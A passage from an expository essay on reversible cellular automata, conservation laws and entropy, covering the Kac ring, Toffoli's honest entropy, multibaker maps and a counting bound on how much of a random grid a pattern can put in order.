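- A lone live cell on a previously empty grid has total a, and a step later it has total b. So a = b.
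- A block present in both configurations has total 4c. The next grid is empty, so the total becomes 4b. So c = b.
- A row of three live cells on a previously empty grid has total 3a. One step later the row is in the previous grid and a column of three is in the present one. The middle cell is live in both, two cells were live only before, and two are live only now, so the total is c + 2b + 2a = 5a.

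If the total never changed, 3a would equal 5a, so all three values would have to be 0. A quantity that depends on several neighbouring cells at once might still be conserved.

Reversibility does not guarantee conservation of momentum either, even when the live count is conserved. In the billiard-ball rule, a single live cell that hits a mirror bounces straight back, and the mirror doesn't move. Toffoli and Margolus note that it is much easier to build a desired conservation law into a rule than to discover the laws of a given rule. Designers can also end up with more conservation laws than they want. One gas-like rule in their review conserves energy and momentum as intended, but it also separately conserves the horizontal momentum in every row and the vertical momentum in every column. Real fluids don't have these extra conservation laws, which make the simulated fluid flow incorrectly.

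In physics, Noether's theorem derives conservation laws from symmetries, and something similar may hold for some automata. *Towards a Noether-like conservation law theorem for one dimensional reversible cellular automata* connects the conservation laws of certain reversible rules to ways of dividing the cell states into two classes that fit the rule's algebra. Exhaustive tests of examples found no other conservation laws, but it is only a conjecture that there are none in general.

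Reversibility by itself guarantees only that information survives, not that objects are sturdy. Margolus writes that some reversible automata turn a simple start into a random-looking mess very quickly. Critters gliders are sturdy because of reversibility and conservation together, and because few small patterns in Critters can move. Altair's "most" is therefore too strong, though it fits the rules he recommends (Critters, the billiard-ball rule and the Single Rotation Rule).

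### Conservation without reversibility

A rule can also conserve live cells while it erases information. Rule 184, one of the 256 two-state rules on a row of cells in which each cell depends on itself and its two immediate neighbours, is a simple model of traffic. A live cell is a car, and at each step every car moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. Otherwise it waits. Cars neither appear nor vanish, and *A class of cellular automata equivalent to deterministic particle systems* uses the rule as its first example of conservation. But these two roads have the same successor:

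```
. # # .   -->   . # . #
# . # .   -->   . # . #
```

On the upper road the first car is stuck behind the second, and on the lower road both cars move. Afterwards the two roads look the same, so nobody can tell which arrangement came before.

Among simple rules, conservation seems to go with erasure more often than with interesting reversible behavior. Wolfram reports in *A New Kind of Science* that five of the 256 rules conserve the number of live cells, and Baird and Fagin (2010) list the same five in *Faster Methods for Identifying Nontrivial Energy Conservation Functions for Cellular Automata*. One leaves every cell unchanged, two shift the whole row sideways, and the last two are rule 184 and its mirror image. Wolfram counts 428 conserving rules with five-cell neighbourhoods, and the reversible ones only shift the row or leave it unchanged.

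All four combinations therefore occur:

| | Conserves the live count | Does not conserve it |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Billiard-ball rule, Single Rotation Rule | Ising rule, second-order Life |
| Irreversible | Rule 184 | Game of Life |

### Conserved quantities in Life

Life does not conserve any quantity that assigns a fixed nonzero value to each live cell. According to a test in *Conserved quantities*, changing one cell must alter a conserved total by the same amount before and after a step. The totals for an empty grid and a grid with one live cell differ by that cell's value. After one step both grids are empty and their totals are equal, so the value must be zero.

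This leaves quantities that depend on small patterns rather than single cells, such as the number of adjacent live pairs. Baird and Fagin searched for these systematically. They treated the value of each possible pattern in a small rectangular window as an unknown, and used each configuration to write an equation setting the total before a step equal to the total after it. They had to exclude trivial solutions, which hold for every rule because of how the patterns fit together. Wolfram Science, the website of Wolfram's book, gives the example of a ring of cells, where the number of changes from live to dead going around the ring always equals the number from dead to live.

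Baird and Fagin found no nontrivial conserved quantity for Life with a window of up to 13 cells. They did find some for about forty of the roughly 131,000 rules that, like Life, depend only on a cell's own state and its number of live neighbours. One of these rules kills isolated live cells and changes nothing else, so it conserves the number of adjacent live pairs.

Their search does not rule out a conserved quantity with a larger window, but physicists usually assume there is none. *Phase transitions in a conservative Game of Life* (2021), for example, describes Life as lacking conserved quantities and then changes the rule to keep the number of live cells fixed.

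If a conserved quantity with a larger window does exist, it must have the same total on a grid full of distant gliders and blocks as on an empty grid. With the empty window counted as 0, the totals of distant objects add up. When an eater swallows a glider, the total before is the eater's plus the glider's, and the total after is the eater's alone, so the glider's total must be zero. Anything that gliders can produce by colliding on an empty grid, including the two-by-two block, must therefore also have a total of zero.

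These results concern conserved quantities that are sums of local contributions. If any property of the whole grid counts, every deterministic rule on a finite grid conserves something, such as which cycle the grid will end up in. But finding that cycle generally requires running the automaton, and unlike energy, this property isn't located at particular places on the grid.

### Toffoli's embedding

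Reversible cellular automata can carry out universal computation. Toffoli showed in 1977 that any cellular automaton, even an irreversible one, can run inside a reversible one with one more dimension, which keeps a complete history of the simulated world. For some years before that, it seemed that reversible automata might be too limited to be of much interest. Toffoli and Margolus recount that Arthur Burks had conjectured that none could carry out universal computation, and that Aladyev had then appeared to prove it.

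A simple version for Life uses a stack of two-dimensional layers. Each cell has a working bit, a record bit and a marker that never changes. The marker is on throughout one layer, the working layer, which starts with a Life configuration in its working bits. All the other working bits are off, and so are all the record bits. Each step has two parts:

1. In the working layer, the rule computes Life's next configuration, combines it with the record bits by the same subtraction as in a second-order rule, and puts the result in the working bits. The old configuration goes into the record bits.
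2. All record bits in the stack move up one layer.

Because the layers below are blank, blank record bits arrive in the working layer at every step. The subtraction then changes nothing, and the working bits follow Life exactly. After three steps the stack looks like this:

```
layer 3     record of step 0
layer 2     record of step 1
layer 1     record of step 2
layer 0     Life at step 3     (working layer)
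layer -1    blank
```

To run the rule backwards, one moves the records down a layer, reads the old configuration from the record bits, and uses it to undo the subtraction. This works whatever the stack contains, even if it didn't start out blank, so the rule is reversible.

With the same 16 equally likely starts for the two-by-two square, the working layer's entropy falls from 4 bits to 0.90 after one step, just as in Life. The layer above now holds the original square, so the whole stack still has 4 bits. An eater in the working layer can still eat a glider, and the record of the glider leaves the area. So a reversible world can contain a region that behaves exactly like an irreversible one, as long as blank layers keep arriving and there is room for the records outside the region.

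The method wastes space. A 100-by-100 Life grid fills 10,000 record cells at every step, or a million in 100 steps, but the whole stack never has more than 10,000 bits of entropy because the starting grid determines the rest. Toffoli and Margolus say that the original embedding bypassed the issue of entropy balance. A self-contained reversible computer also needs circuits to handle that balance. They compare these circuits to the systems that supply energy and remove heat in an ordinary computer.

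Toffoli conjectured that the extra dimension was unavoidable. A later proof confirmed this for any automaton with a Garden of Eden, provided the embedding meets a mild condition. Simulations that don't meet this condition can work without the extra dimension. Kenichi Morita's, for example, sends the erased information into the empty space around the pattern, and each simulated step takes longer as the pattern gets larger.

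## Why does entropy seem to rise in a world that loses no information?

The layered world that simulates Life keeps its 4 bits at every step, even though its working layer loses most of them. Every reversible rule conserves the entropy of the full distribution because no two configurations merge. In classical mechanics, the corresponding result follows from Liouville's theorem, under which a set of states keeps its volume as it moves.

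Yet milk spreads through coffee and gas escapes from an opened bottle, and thermodynamics describes both as a rise in entropy. Physicists can't list the position of every molecule, so they use a summary, such as the density in each region, and count the exact states that fit it. The logarithm of that count is the coarse-grained entropy. In a row of four cells, the summary "no live cells" fits one configuration (0 bits), and "two live cells" fits six (2.6 bits). A reversible rule can turn the empty row into a row with two live cells, which raises the coarse-grained entropy by 2.6 bits, even though anyone who knows the exact row is as certain as before.

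### The Kac ring

The mathematician Mark Kac devised a simple model of this in the 1950s. A ring of sites holds one ball per site, black or white, and some of the edges between neighbouring sites carry a fixed marker. At each step every ball moves one site clockwise, and a ball that crosses a marked edge changes colour. Moving the balls back and changing the same colours again undoes the step, so the rule is reversible. (The ring is a cellular automaton if each cell holds a ball's colour and a bit for whether the next edge has a marker.)

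With 1,000 sites, 100 randomly placed markers and only black balls at the start, 100 balls cross a marker in the first step and turn white, which leaves 900 black and 100 white. The next step depends on how many balls of each colour are about to cross a marker. The simplest guess is a tenth of each. Then 90 black balls turn white and 10 white ones turn black, which gives 820 black and 180 white. The imbalance, black minus white, has gone from 1,000 to 800 to 640. Under this guess it is multiplied by 0.8 at every step, or by 1 − 2μ if a fraction μ of the edges have markers.

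| Step | Black | White | Coarse-grained entropy of the colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 bits |
| 1 | 900 | 100 | 464 bits |
| 2 | 820 | 180 | 675 bits |
| 5 | 664 | 336 | 916 bits |
| 10 | 554 | 446 | 986 bits |

After ten steps the imbalance is about 11% of its original size, and the coarse-grained entropy is close to its maximum of 995 bits. But someone who knows where the markers are can work out every ball's colour at every step, so for that person the full entropy stays at zero.

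The guess corresponds to Ludwig Boltzmann's assumption of "molecular chaos", that colliding molecules have unrelated velocities. Chakraborty (2026), in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, checks the guess on the ring by solving the model exactly. A ball that started black is black after t steps if it has crossed an even number of markers. If each edge has an independent one-in-ten chance of a marker, the average imbalance per ball is the sum of C(t, j) (−0.1)^j 0.9^(t−j) over all j from 0 to t, where C(t, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the t edges. By the binomial theorem, this equals (0.9 − 0.1)^t, or 0.8^t, for any t up to 1,000. Fixing the number of markers at exactly 100 hardly changes the early values.

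This is an average over marker placements, and individual rings scatter around it. Relative to the size of the ring, the scatter shrinks as one over the square root of the number of sites, from a few percent for 1,000 sites to about a thirtieth of that for a million. *Time-Reversal and Entropy* likewise reports that the imbalance follows the law for the overwhelming majority of placements. One exception is a ring with a marker on every tenth edge. Each ball crosses exactly one marker in ten steps, so all the balls are white after ten steps and black again after twenty.

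### Correlations that the count ignores

Suppose an observer knows that there are 100 markers but not where they are. About 2^464 placements are possible, so the ring starts with 464 bits of entropy, all of it in the markers. After one step, each of the 100 white balls stands just past a marker, so the colours also have 464 bits. Adding the two gives 928 bits, but the ring as a whole still has 464, because the markers' positions can be worked out from the colours. The sum double-counts 464 bits of mutual information, the amount by which knowing one part of the world reduces uncertainty about another.

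The connection is harder to see after ten steps. Two neighbouring balls now differ in colour if there is a marker on either the edge between them or the edge ten places behind it, but not both. When we only count the black balls, we ignore such relations and treat all 2^986 arrangements with 554 black balls as equally likely, although at most 2^464 colour patterns could have arisen from the start.

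*Hamiltonian Heat Baths, Coarse-Graining and Irreversibility* (Ding and Cates, 2025) gives a similar account of an object in contact with a large heat bath. The full entropy of the two together stays constant, but thermodynamic entropy rises because it leaves out the increasingly complex correlations between them.

### The objections from time reversal and recurrence

In 1876 Josef Loschmidt objected that reversible mechanics cannot imply a one-way law, because for every motion that raises entropy there is a reversed motion that lowers it. For example, if the balls in the ring start moving anticlockwise after ten steps, they are all black again ten steps later. Under the 0.8 law, the imbalance would instead shrink further, to about 1%.

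The law fails here because of the correlations. After one clockwise step there are 900 black balls and 100 white ones. If the balls continue clockwise, about ten of the white balls cross a marker next, but if they reverse direction, all 100 white balls cross one and no black balls do. The guess that a tenth of each colour will cross next is therefore good in one direction and badly wrong in the other, even though the arrangement of colours is the same.

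Ding and Cates use such reversals to criticize a common way of computing coarse-grained entropy, which smooths the distribution after each step and then evolves the smoothed version. Entropy computed this way keeps rising after a reversal, even as a gas returns to the half of the box it came from, so the same state has two different entropies. Ding and Cates propose smoothing only to calculate the entropy, while the exact distribution goes on evolving. Counting the black balls on the real ring meets this requirement, so the coarse-grained entropy correctly falls back to zero.

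An agent who can turn the ring around therefore has control that the count leaves out. Wallace (2023), in *Thermodynamics with and without irreversibility*, argues that the principle that entropy does not decrease is always relative to a coarse-graining, and that an agent with finer control can violate it. He does not extend this to every version of the second law, since even complete microscopic control would not allow a cyclic process whose only effect is to turn heat into work.

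Ernst Zermelo's objection of 1896 concerns recurrence. A finite reversible world eventually returns to its start, so its coarse-grained entropy cannot rise forever. After 1,000 steps each ball on the ring has crossed all 100 markers and has its old colour back, because 100 is even. With an odd number of markers every colour would be swapped at that point, and the return would take 2,000 steps. With 100 markers and an all-black start, the ring also unmixes in the way it mixed. Step 990 has exactly as many black balls as step 10, and step 999 has 900. (Chakraborty's average imbalance regrows only between steps 1,000 and 2,000, because it combines rings with even and odd numbers of markers, which cancel out around step 1,000.)

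The model returns this quickly because it passes through at most 2,000 of its 2^1,000 colour patterns. Kac also proved that, for a system that eventually visits all its states, the average time to return to a set of states is one over the fraction of states in the set. Such a system with 1,000 balls would take 2^1,000 steps on average to return to its single all-black pattern. The molecules of a gas would take vastly longer to gather in half of their container. Zermelo's objection is correct, but these returns take far too long for anyone to observe.

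### Why the starting state matters

Large numbers explain why unmixing is rare, but not why mixing happens in only one direction of time. Suppose a ring has 554 black balls, and the colours have no special relation to the markers. Ten steps later the imbalance will very probably be smaller. The same reasoning, applied anticlockwise, implies that it was very probably smaller ten steps earlier too. This inference about the past would be wrong for a ring that began all black.

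*Information dynamics and the arrow of time* (2021) argues by elimination that if the laws treat both directions of time alike, only a special starting state can distinguish them. The all-black start is special because few patterns are so lopsided, and because it has no relation to the positions of the markers. Lopsidedness alone would not be enough, because if 900 balls are black and each of the 100 white ones stands just in front of a marker, the next step makes every ball black. The hypothesis that the real universe began in a state of exceptionally low entropy is called the Past Hypothesis.

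### Toffoli's honest entropy

Toffoli (2016), in *Entropy? Honest!*, attributes the rise to how the observer keeps track of the system's state. He treats entropy as a property of a description, the number of states that match it, and leaves out the logarithm until later. Suppose a friend shuffles a deck of cards until the ace of spades is on top. The description "ace of spades on top" fits 51! orders. Someone who memorizes the order of the whole deck has a description that fits only one. If a month later that person remembers only the ace and that the king of hearts comes right after the queen, the number has risen to 50!, even though the deck has not changed.

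Toffoli draws a system's states as points, with an arrow from each to its successor, and puts a token on every state the system might be in. Under a reversible rule (he says "invertible"), two tokens never land on the same point, so the number of states the system might be in stays constant. Under an irreversible rule, tokens can land on the same point, which reduces that number. In one of his examples, the states are the numbers 0 to 9, and each step halves the number, rounding down. Five tokens that start on the odd numbers all end up on 0.

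The number of tokens can also increase. In another of Toffoli's examples, the diagram is smudged and the observer can't tell which of two points an arrow leads to, so the safe course is to put a token on both. Noise from outside also adds tokens, as do approximations the observer makes to save effort. Toffoli calls an entropy "honest" if the observer adds an upper bound for every such source of uncertainty.

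His strong second law states that honest entropy never decreases if and only if the system is invertible. In an invertible system, possibilities never merge, and an honest observer's ignorance can only add more. In a non-invertible system, at least two states have the same successor. If an observer knows that the system is in one of those two states and there is no noise, the two possibilities become one. Honest entropy can therefore fall, though it can also stay constant or rise, for example if noise adds possibilities faster than the rule merges them.

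Toffoli concludes that the second law is a fact about counting, which applies to physics because physical laws appear to be invertible. The law holds only for an observer who doesn't look at the system again. Suppose 100 tokens, white on one side and black on the other, all start white side up, and at each step someone turns over one chosen at random. For an observer in another room who knows only the number of turns, the entropy by Shannon's formula is 6.6 bits after the first turn and 12.2 after the second, and it never falls. Another observer sees the tokens through frosted glass and can estimate how many are black. If the second turn undoes the first, this observer's entropy drops back to zero. Toffoli calls looking at the tokens in this way peeking, and attributes the fluctuations of coarse-grained entropy to it.

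On the Kac ring, an observer who knows the starting colours and the number of markers, and who reasons perfectly, always calculates an entropy of 464 bits. The entropy rises only if the observer stops tracking the correlations. This explains the increase well, but it doesn't provide an arrow of time. An observer who knows the present and works backwards through an invertible system, with the same blurring and approximations, would find that entropy rises towards the past. Entropy rises towards the future because we assume that the observer's knowledge is about the start.

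### Deriving a second law for summaries

An observer who discards fine detail at every step needs a guarantee that the detail won't matter later. Ebtekar and Hutter (2023), in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, point out that a typical starting state ensures only that entropy will not fall below its initial value. Later states are no longer typical, so the argument can't be repeated from them. Ebtekar and Hutter therefore assume that the summary the observer keeps follows its own law, which doesn't depend on the discarded detail.

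We divide the full states into cells, so that all the states in a cell share a summary. For a finite world, let π(x) be the number of states in cell x, and let P(x→y) be the fraction of them whose successors are in cell y. The Markov assumption is that a system in cell x moves to cell y with probability P(x→y), whatever cells it visited before. The system then behaves as if its exact state were picked afresh at random from its cell at every step.

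Now let μ(x) be the probability of cell x at one step and ν(y) the probability of cell y at the next. The entropy of being in cell x is log2 (π(x)/μ(x)), and its average is the Shannon entropy of the cells plus the average logarithm of their size. The entropy production D of a move from x to y is the new value minus the old one:

D = log2 (π(y)/ν(y)) − log2 (π(x)/μ(x))

The proof that D is at least zero on average has three steps (Ebtekar and Hutter take every cell to have some probability, however small):

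1. By the definition of D, 2^(−D) = π(x) ν(y) ÷ (μ(x) π(y)).
2. To average this, multiply by the probability of the move, μ(x) P(x→y), and add up all the moves. The μ(x) cancels. For each y this leaves ν(y)/π(y) times the sum of π(x) P(x→y) over all x. That sum is the number of states that arrive in y. Under a reversible rule on a finite world it equals π(y), because each state in y has exactly one predecessor. So each y contributes ν(y), and the total is 1.
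3. By Jensen's inequality, the average of 2^(−D) is at least 2 raised to minus the average of D. Since the first is 1, the average of D can't be negative.

A single move can still lower the entropy, but large drops are improbable because each adds a large term to an average that must equal 1.

Daniel C gives the same derivation in support of his view of optimization, and presents the Markov property as something that reversibility makes possible. Reversibility supplies only the count in the second step, however. A world with eight states shows the difference:

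```
small cell: a1, a2        large cell: b1 to b6

a1 -> b1 -> b2 -> b3 -> b4 -> b5 -> b6 -> a1
a2 -> a2
```

Suppose the system is equally likely to start in a1 or a2. The entropy of the summary is 1 bit. After one step the system is in each cell with probability 1/2, and the entropy is 2.79 bits. The state that left the small cell is now at b1 and takes six more steps to return, so the entropy stays at 2.79 bits until the seventh step, when it falls back to 1. Under the Markov assumption, one sixth of the probability in the large cell would move back at the second step, half of that in the small cell would leave, and the entropy would rise to 2.97 bits on its way to 3. The rule is reversible throughout, and the second law fails for the summary because the system's next move depends on how it entered its cell.

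### Multibaker maps

In some reversible worlds the Markov assumption holds exactly. These worlds are based on the baker's map, which stretches a square to twice its width and half its height, cuts it down the middle and stacks one half on the other. If we write a point's two coordinates in binary as a single row of digits, endless in both directions, the map shifts the row by one place.

A multibaker map adds a visible part whose movements depend on the digits. A simple example is a walker on a line, together with such a row of digits. At each step the row shifts one place to the left, and the walker goes right if the digit now in the centre is 1 and left if it is 0. The step is reversible because the digit is still in the row, so one can read it, move the walker back and shift the row to the right.

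If the digits are initially independent fair coin flips, an observer who sees only the walker sees a perfect random walk. The entropy of the walker's position is 0 bits at the start, 1 bit after one step, 1.5 after two and 1.81 after three. The full entropy doesn't change, since the used digits determine how far the walker has moved. Unlike the balls on the Kac ring, the walker never meets the same digit twice, so its correlations with used digits never affect later steps.

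Altaner and Vollmer (2012), in *A microscopic perspective on stochastic thermodynamics*, generalized the construction so that the visible part can simulate any Markov process. Ebtekar and Hutter present a simpler version. They regard these maps as rigorous proof that irreversible large-scale behavior is compatible with reversible underlying laws.

The direction of time comes entirely from the digits. Running the example backwards after ten steps returns the walker to its starting point, because each used digit matches the move it caused. If all the digits are first replaced with fresh coin flips, the walker wanders further away instead, and entropy rises in the backward direction too. Ebtekar and Hutter cite a proof that, for certain extensions of these maps, entropy rises in both directions away from the moment when the starting distribution is set, except during a short period around it.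 They compare that moment to the Big Bang.

*Modeling the Arrows of Time with Causal Multibaker Maps* (2024) lets several such systems interact. The same kind of starting state then produces a second asymmetry, in which one system can keep a reliable record of another's past but not of its future.

The maps have a built-in supply of fresh randomness. More realistic systems would have to produce something similar through their own chaotic motion. Ebtekar and Hutter describe it as an open problem to characterize when a summary of such a system is even approximately Markovian.

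## How much of a random region can a pattern put in order under a reversible rule?

Coarse-grained entropy depends on how the observer chooses to summarize configurations, but the number of full configurations does not. A reversible rule never turns two different configurations into the same one, so this number limits what any machine can do to surroundings that its builder could not foresee.

### Three small tables

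Yudkowsky explained the limit in 2008 with pairs of small systems. X has eight possible states, and Y and M have four each. Each line gives a pair's starting state and the state it turns into.

```
REFRIGERATOR         FORBIDDEN            DEMON

X1 Y1 -> X2 Y1       X2 Y1 -> X2 Y1       M1 Y1 -> M1 Y1
X1 Y2 -> X4 Y1       X2 Y2 -> X2 Y1       M2 Y2 -> M2 Y1
X1 Y3 -> X6 Y1       X2 Y3 -> X2 Y1       M3 Y3 -> M3 Y1
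X1 Y4 -> X8 Y1       X2 Y4 -> X2 Y1       M4 Y4 -> M4 Y1
```

In the refrigerator, X starts in state 1, and Y may be in any of its four states. Afterwards Y is certainly in state 1, but X may be in state 2, 4, 6 or 8. There are still four possibilities for the pair, but 2 bits of entropy have moved from Y to X.

In the forbidden table, Y again ends in state 1, but X always ends in state 2. All four starts lead to the same end state, which cannot happen under a reversible rule.

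M is a Maxwell's demon that already has a record of Y's state. Because the record is correct, only four of the 16 combinations of M and Y can occur at the start. These lead to four different final combinations, all with Y in state 1, so the rule can be reversible even though M never changes. At the start, M and Y have 2 bits of entropy each but only 2 bits together, so they share 2 bits of mutual information, which the demon uses up.

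Without a matching record, the demon would do no better than chance. All 16 combinations could then occur, and only four have Y in state 1. A reversible rule can take at most four of the 16 starts to those four combinations, so the demon would succeed at most a quarter of the time, which is how often Y would be in state 1 by luck.

### The general bound

The same count works for a grid of *n* two-state cells. A builder chooses the states of *a* cells, which form the pattern, and every other cell is live or dead with equal probability. The goal requires *k* bits of steering if a fraction 2^(−*k*) of all configurations achieve it. For example, clearing 50 particular cells requires 50 bits.

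1. There are 2^(n−a) equally likely starts, because the builder has fixed a of the n cells.
2. There are 2^(n−k) successful configurations.
3. Under a reversible rule, different starts have different ends after any number of steps. So at most 2^(n−k) starts can end in success.
4. Dividing by the number of starts gives

probability of success ≤ 2^(a−k)

Counting alone does not rule out a pattern of 100 cells reliably clearing 100 others. A pattern of that size has at most a one in 1,024 chance of clearing 110 cells, and at most a one in a million chance of clearing 120.

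This limit does not depend on the pattern's design. The pattern may contain sensors, a computer and spaceships, but these are all made of cells in the grid, so the count already includes the information they gather and everything they do.

Russell O'Connor's *Jaynes on Entropy*, a summary of the physicist E. T. Jaynes's account of the second law, gives the same bound for physics. If a process starts in a random state fitting description A, the chance that it ends in a state fitting description B is at most 2^(S_B − S_A), where S_A and S_B are the entropies of A and B in bits. On the grid, A is "the pattern is in place", with an entropy of n − a bits, and B is "the goal has been reached", with an entropy of n − k bits.

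O'Connor also considers a heat engine whose cold side is at room temperature. Its chance of producing one microcalorie more work than the second law allows is less than about 10 to the power of minus 440 trillion. For one zeptojoule (a billionth of a trillionth of a joule), which corresponds to about a third of a bit, the upper limit is 79%. The limit therefore allows tiny violations to be common but practically rules out any that a person could notice.

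A commenter on *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research* made the stronger claim that long-term optimization is impossible in a finite reversible world, because the world visits all accessible states equally often. Another replied that the starting state determines which states are accessible, so an optimizer can still influence the long run. The reply is right, but the bound limits this influence. The bound holds at every step, so it also holds for the average share of time that the world spends in the target, and choosing *a* cells can raise that share by a factor of at most 2^*a*.

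### A smiley face on a random grid

Flint's question about Life is a good test case. A grid of 10^30 by 10^30 cells is random except for a 10^20 by 10^20 square in one corner, which a builder sets without seeing the rest. Can the builder set the square so that the whole grid looks like a giant smiley face after 10^60 steps?

No square can work for every possible surrounding. Richard Kennaway pointed out in the comments that the opposite corner might contain the same pattern rotated 180 degrees, with only dead cells in between. The grid would then keep that symmetry forever, and a smiley face doesn't have it. Flint therefore changed the question to require success in at least 99% of cases.

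Under a reversible rule, the answer is no. An exact picture takes 10^60 bits of steering and the square supplies 10^40, so the probability of success is at most

2^(10^40 − 10^60)

The square holds only one cell in 10^20, so subtracting its contribution hardly changes the exponent. Lowering the required success rate from 99% to 1% doesn't help much either, since it gains the builder less than 7 bits. Accepting the face at any position, at any of 10^30 sizes, and at any of the first 10^60 steps gains about 500 more.

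Flint says that the picture only needs to be approximately right. If 1% of the cells may be wrong, about 2^(0.081 × 10^60) configurations are close enough to a given picture, where 0.081 is the entropy in bits of a cell that is wrong with probability 1%. The goal still takes about 0.919 × 10^60 bits. Tolerating a few errors helps little because only a tiny fraction of all configurations have so few errors.

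The square would also fail to produce a very faint picture. If 60% of the cells in the dark areas are live and 40% in the light areas, then 40% of all cells differ from the sharp picture. Reaching such a configuration still takes about 2.9 × 10^58 bits. A random grid differs from any picture in about half of its cells, and after the square has acted, more than 49.99999999% of the cells will almost certainly still be wrong.

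The bound also allows the square to put in order, with any reasonable probability, an area about as large as itself. If that area is outside the square, the square's own cells must become disordered.

### Why the bound fails in Life

Flint's original question is about Life, where different starting patterns can lead to the same result, as 11 of the 16 fillings of a two-by-two square do. So the bound doesn't apply to his smiley face.

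In the comments on Flint's post, Charlie Steiner wrote that the builder would need a special environment with low entropy, as humans do in real life. Another commenter, tailcalled, replied that Life is not reversible, so entropy is probably not the key. Tailcalled is right about Life, but under a reversible rule the builder would need the low-entropy environment Steiner described.

The bound holds for any rule that keeps a completely random grid completely random, even if the rule isn't reversible. Taati (2015) explains in *Statistical equilibrium in deterministic cellular automata* that every rule under which each configuration has at least one predecessor has this property. In one of his examples, which uses an endless row of cells, a cell is live at the next step if exactly one of itself and its right-hand neighbour is live now.

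Each configuration has exactly two predecessors under this rule, so the rule is irreversible. But the chance that two neighbouring cells are live and dead, in that order, at the next step is still 1/4, as it would be for coin flips. This happens when three neighbouring cells are now dead, live, live or live, dead, dead, which are two of the eight equally likely patterns. The same argument works for longer stretches.

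If a completely random grid stays random, it meets the goal at any given later step with probability 2^(−k). It contains the builder's pattern at the start with probability 2^(−a). The probability that both happen is at most 2^(−k), so the probability of success given the pattern is at most 2^(−k) ÷ 2^(−a), which is the same bound as before. This argument also covers infinite grids, as long as the goal concerns a finite region.

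Kari and Taati (2013), in *Statistical Mechanics of Surjective Cellular Automata*, note that such rules erase a vanishing amount of information per cell. Wolfram's ring of 1,002 cells, for example, loses only 2 bits, which raises the upper limit on the probability of success by a factor of four. To exceed the bound significantly, a rule has to erase information in proportion to the size of the grid, as Life does.

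### Sparse surroundings

The researcher Paul Christiano wrote in a comment on Flint's post that the task must be impossible on average under reversible physics. He added that a builder can succeed only by assuming something about the environment, such as sparsity.

The first half of this follows from the bound, but the second depends on what sparsity means. The simplest interpretation is that live cells are rare but otherwise random. The figures below are calculated directly from that assumption.

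If each cell is live with probability 10%, its entropy is 0.469 bits. For 1,000 cells, nearly all the probability falls on about 2^469 configurations. In principle, a reversible rule could map each of these to a different arrangement of 469 cells and leave the other 531 dead. By this count, a machine could clear up to 53% of a large grid, even if its own pattern were negligibly small.

This would be like compressing a file. A file made up mostly of zeros can be stored in less space, which frees the rest of the space it took up. But compressed data look random, with about as many ones as zeros. So about 235 of the 469 cells would be live, compared with only about 100 of the original 1,000.

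### When the rule conserves live cells

Under a rule that conserves the number of live cells, such as the billiard-ball rule, the extra 135 live cells can't come from anywhere. Suppose a grid of 1,000 cells has exactly 100 live ones at random positions, and a machine is supposed to clear half of the grid. Leave out the machine's own cells for now. There are C(1000, 100) possible starts, one for each choice of 100 cells out of 1,000. In a successful end, all 100 live cells are in the other half, so there are only C(500, 100) of these. The probability of success is at most

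C(500, 100) ÷ C(1000, 100) ≈ 2^(−108)

This is also the probability that the chosen half is empty by chance before the machine starts, so no machine can do better than chance, however long it runs.

A similar argument applies to a random gas, in which each cell is independently live with some fixed probability p. A block with j live cells then has probability p^j (1 − p)^(4−j), whichever cells are live. The billiard-ball rule permutes block states only among those with the same number of live cells, which are equally likely. So the gas remains a random gas of the same density at every step. In Critters the same is true at every second step.

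Kari and Taati prove a general theorem of this kind for all rules under which every configuration has a predecessor. Such a rule conserves a quantity exactly when it takes equilibrium distributions for that quantity to other such distributions or to themselves. For the number of live cells, the equilibrium distributions are the random gases. So if a rule does not conserve the live count, a random gas with a density other than one half can't remain the same gas.

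A machine's own cells raise the upper limit on its probability of success. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 cells are the pattern, with 10 live and 10 dead, and the other 90 live cells are scattered at random over the remaining 980. The probability of such a pattern appearing by chance in a given place is about 2^(−35), so the limit rises from 2^(−108) to about 2^(−73). A solid clump of 31 live cells would supply about 110 bits, and the counting argument would then no longer rule out clearing half the grid.

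On a larger grid, the slack still grows only with the size of the pattern. In a gas of 10% density, each live cell of the pattern supplies log2 10 = 3.32 bits and each dead cell supplies 0.152 bits. Clearing a cell also takes 0.152 bits, so a pattern made entirely of live cells can clear at most about 22 times its own area with any reasonable probability. At a density of 0.1%, the limit is about 6,900 times.

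Even if completely filled with live cells, Flint's square could thus clear at most about 2.2 × 10^41 of the 10^60 cells in a grid with 10% density. To have a chance of clearing half the grid, it would need surroundings with fewer than about one live cell in 10^18. A sparser uniform random gas leaves less disorder to remove, but under such a rule a pattern cannot use the gas to help remove it, however sparse the gas is.

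Conservation also rules out some pictures. Donald Hobson, another commenter, gives the example of a state with many negative charges and no positive ones, which our universe could never reach if its total charge is zero. Under the billiard-ball rule, a half-full grid stays half full, so the whole grid can never become a face drawn in thin lines on an empty background, which has too few live cells.

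### When the rule does not conserve them

A gas with one live cell in ten may contain usable order if the rule conserves something else, such as the boundary length in the Ising rule. Kari and Taati simulated this rule from such a gas on a wrapped grid of 200 by 200 cells. Live cells gathered into clusters, and the general appearance stopped changing much after about 10,000 steps. The initial gas was not in equilibrium under this rule, so a machine might have been able to exploit it.

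But the rule may use up such an opportunity without producing anything useful. Taati describes an example on an endless row of cells, the second-order rule whose F copies each cell's right-hand neighbour. Under this rule, a cell is live next if either it was live one step ago or its right-hand neighbour is live now, but not both. Maass and Martínez proved that the rule turns a wide range of random starts, including a 10% gas, into something that looks like fair coin flips. For any stretch of cells of fixed length, the share of steps that are exceptions shrinks to zero as the run gets longer.

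The rule is reversible, so the entropy per cell stays as low as it was. As on the Kac ring, the difference is in correlations, which here span longer and longer stretches of the row.

A pattern placed in the gas at the start can do little to change this. If the pattern would occur by chance with probability q, its presence can raise the probability of any later outcome by a factor of at most 1/q. So at nearly all late steps, the pattern clears a given stretch of r cells with probability at most about 2^(−r)/q. This is essentially the bound for a half-full grid, although counting alone would allow 53% of the row to be clear.

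Under this rule, the effects of separate live cells add up, so no pattern can react to what it meets, and nobody could build a machine in the ordinary sense. Under a rule that allows patterns to react, a machine might be able to use the sparsity before it disappears, so machines in such surroundings need not all fail. Kari and Taati call it an outstanding open problem to find physically interesting automata that provably randomize in the same way.

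### Surroundings that do help

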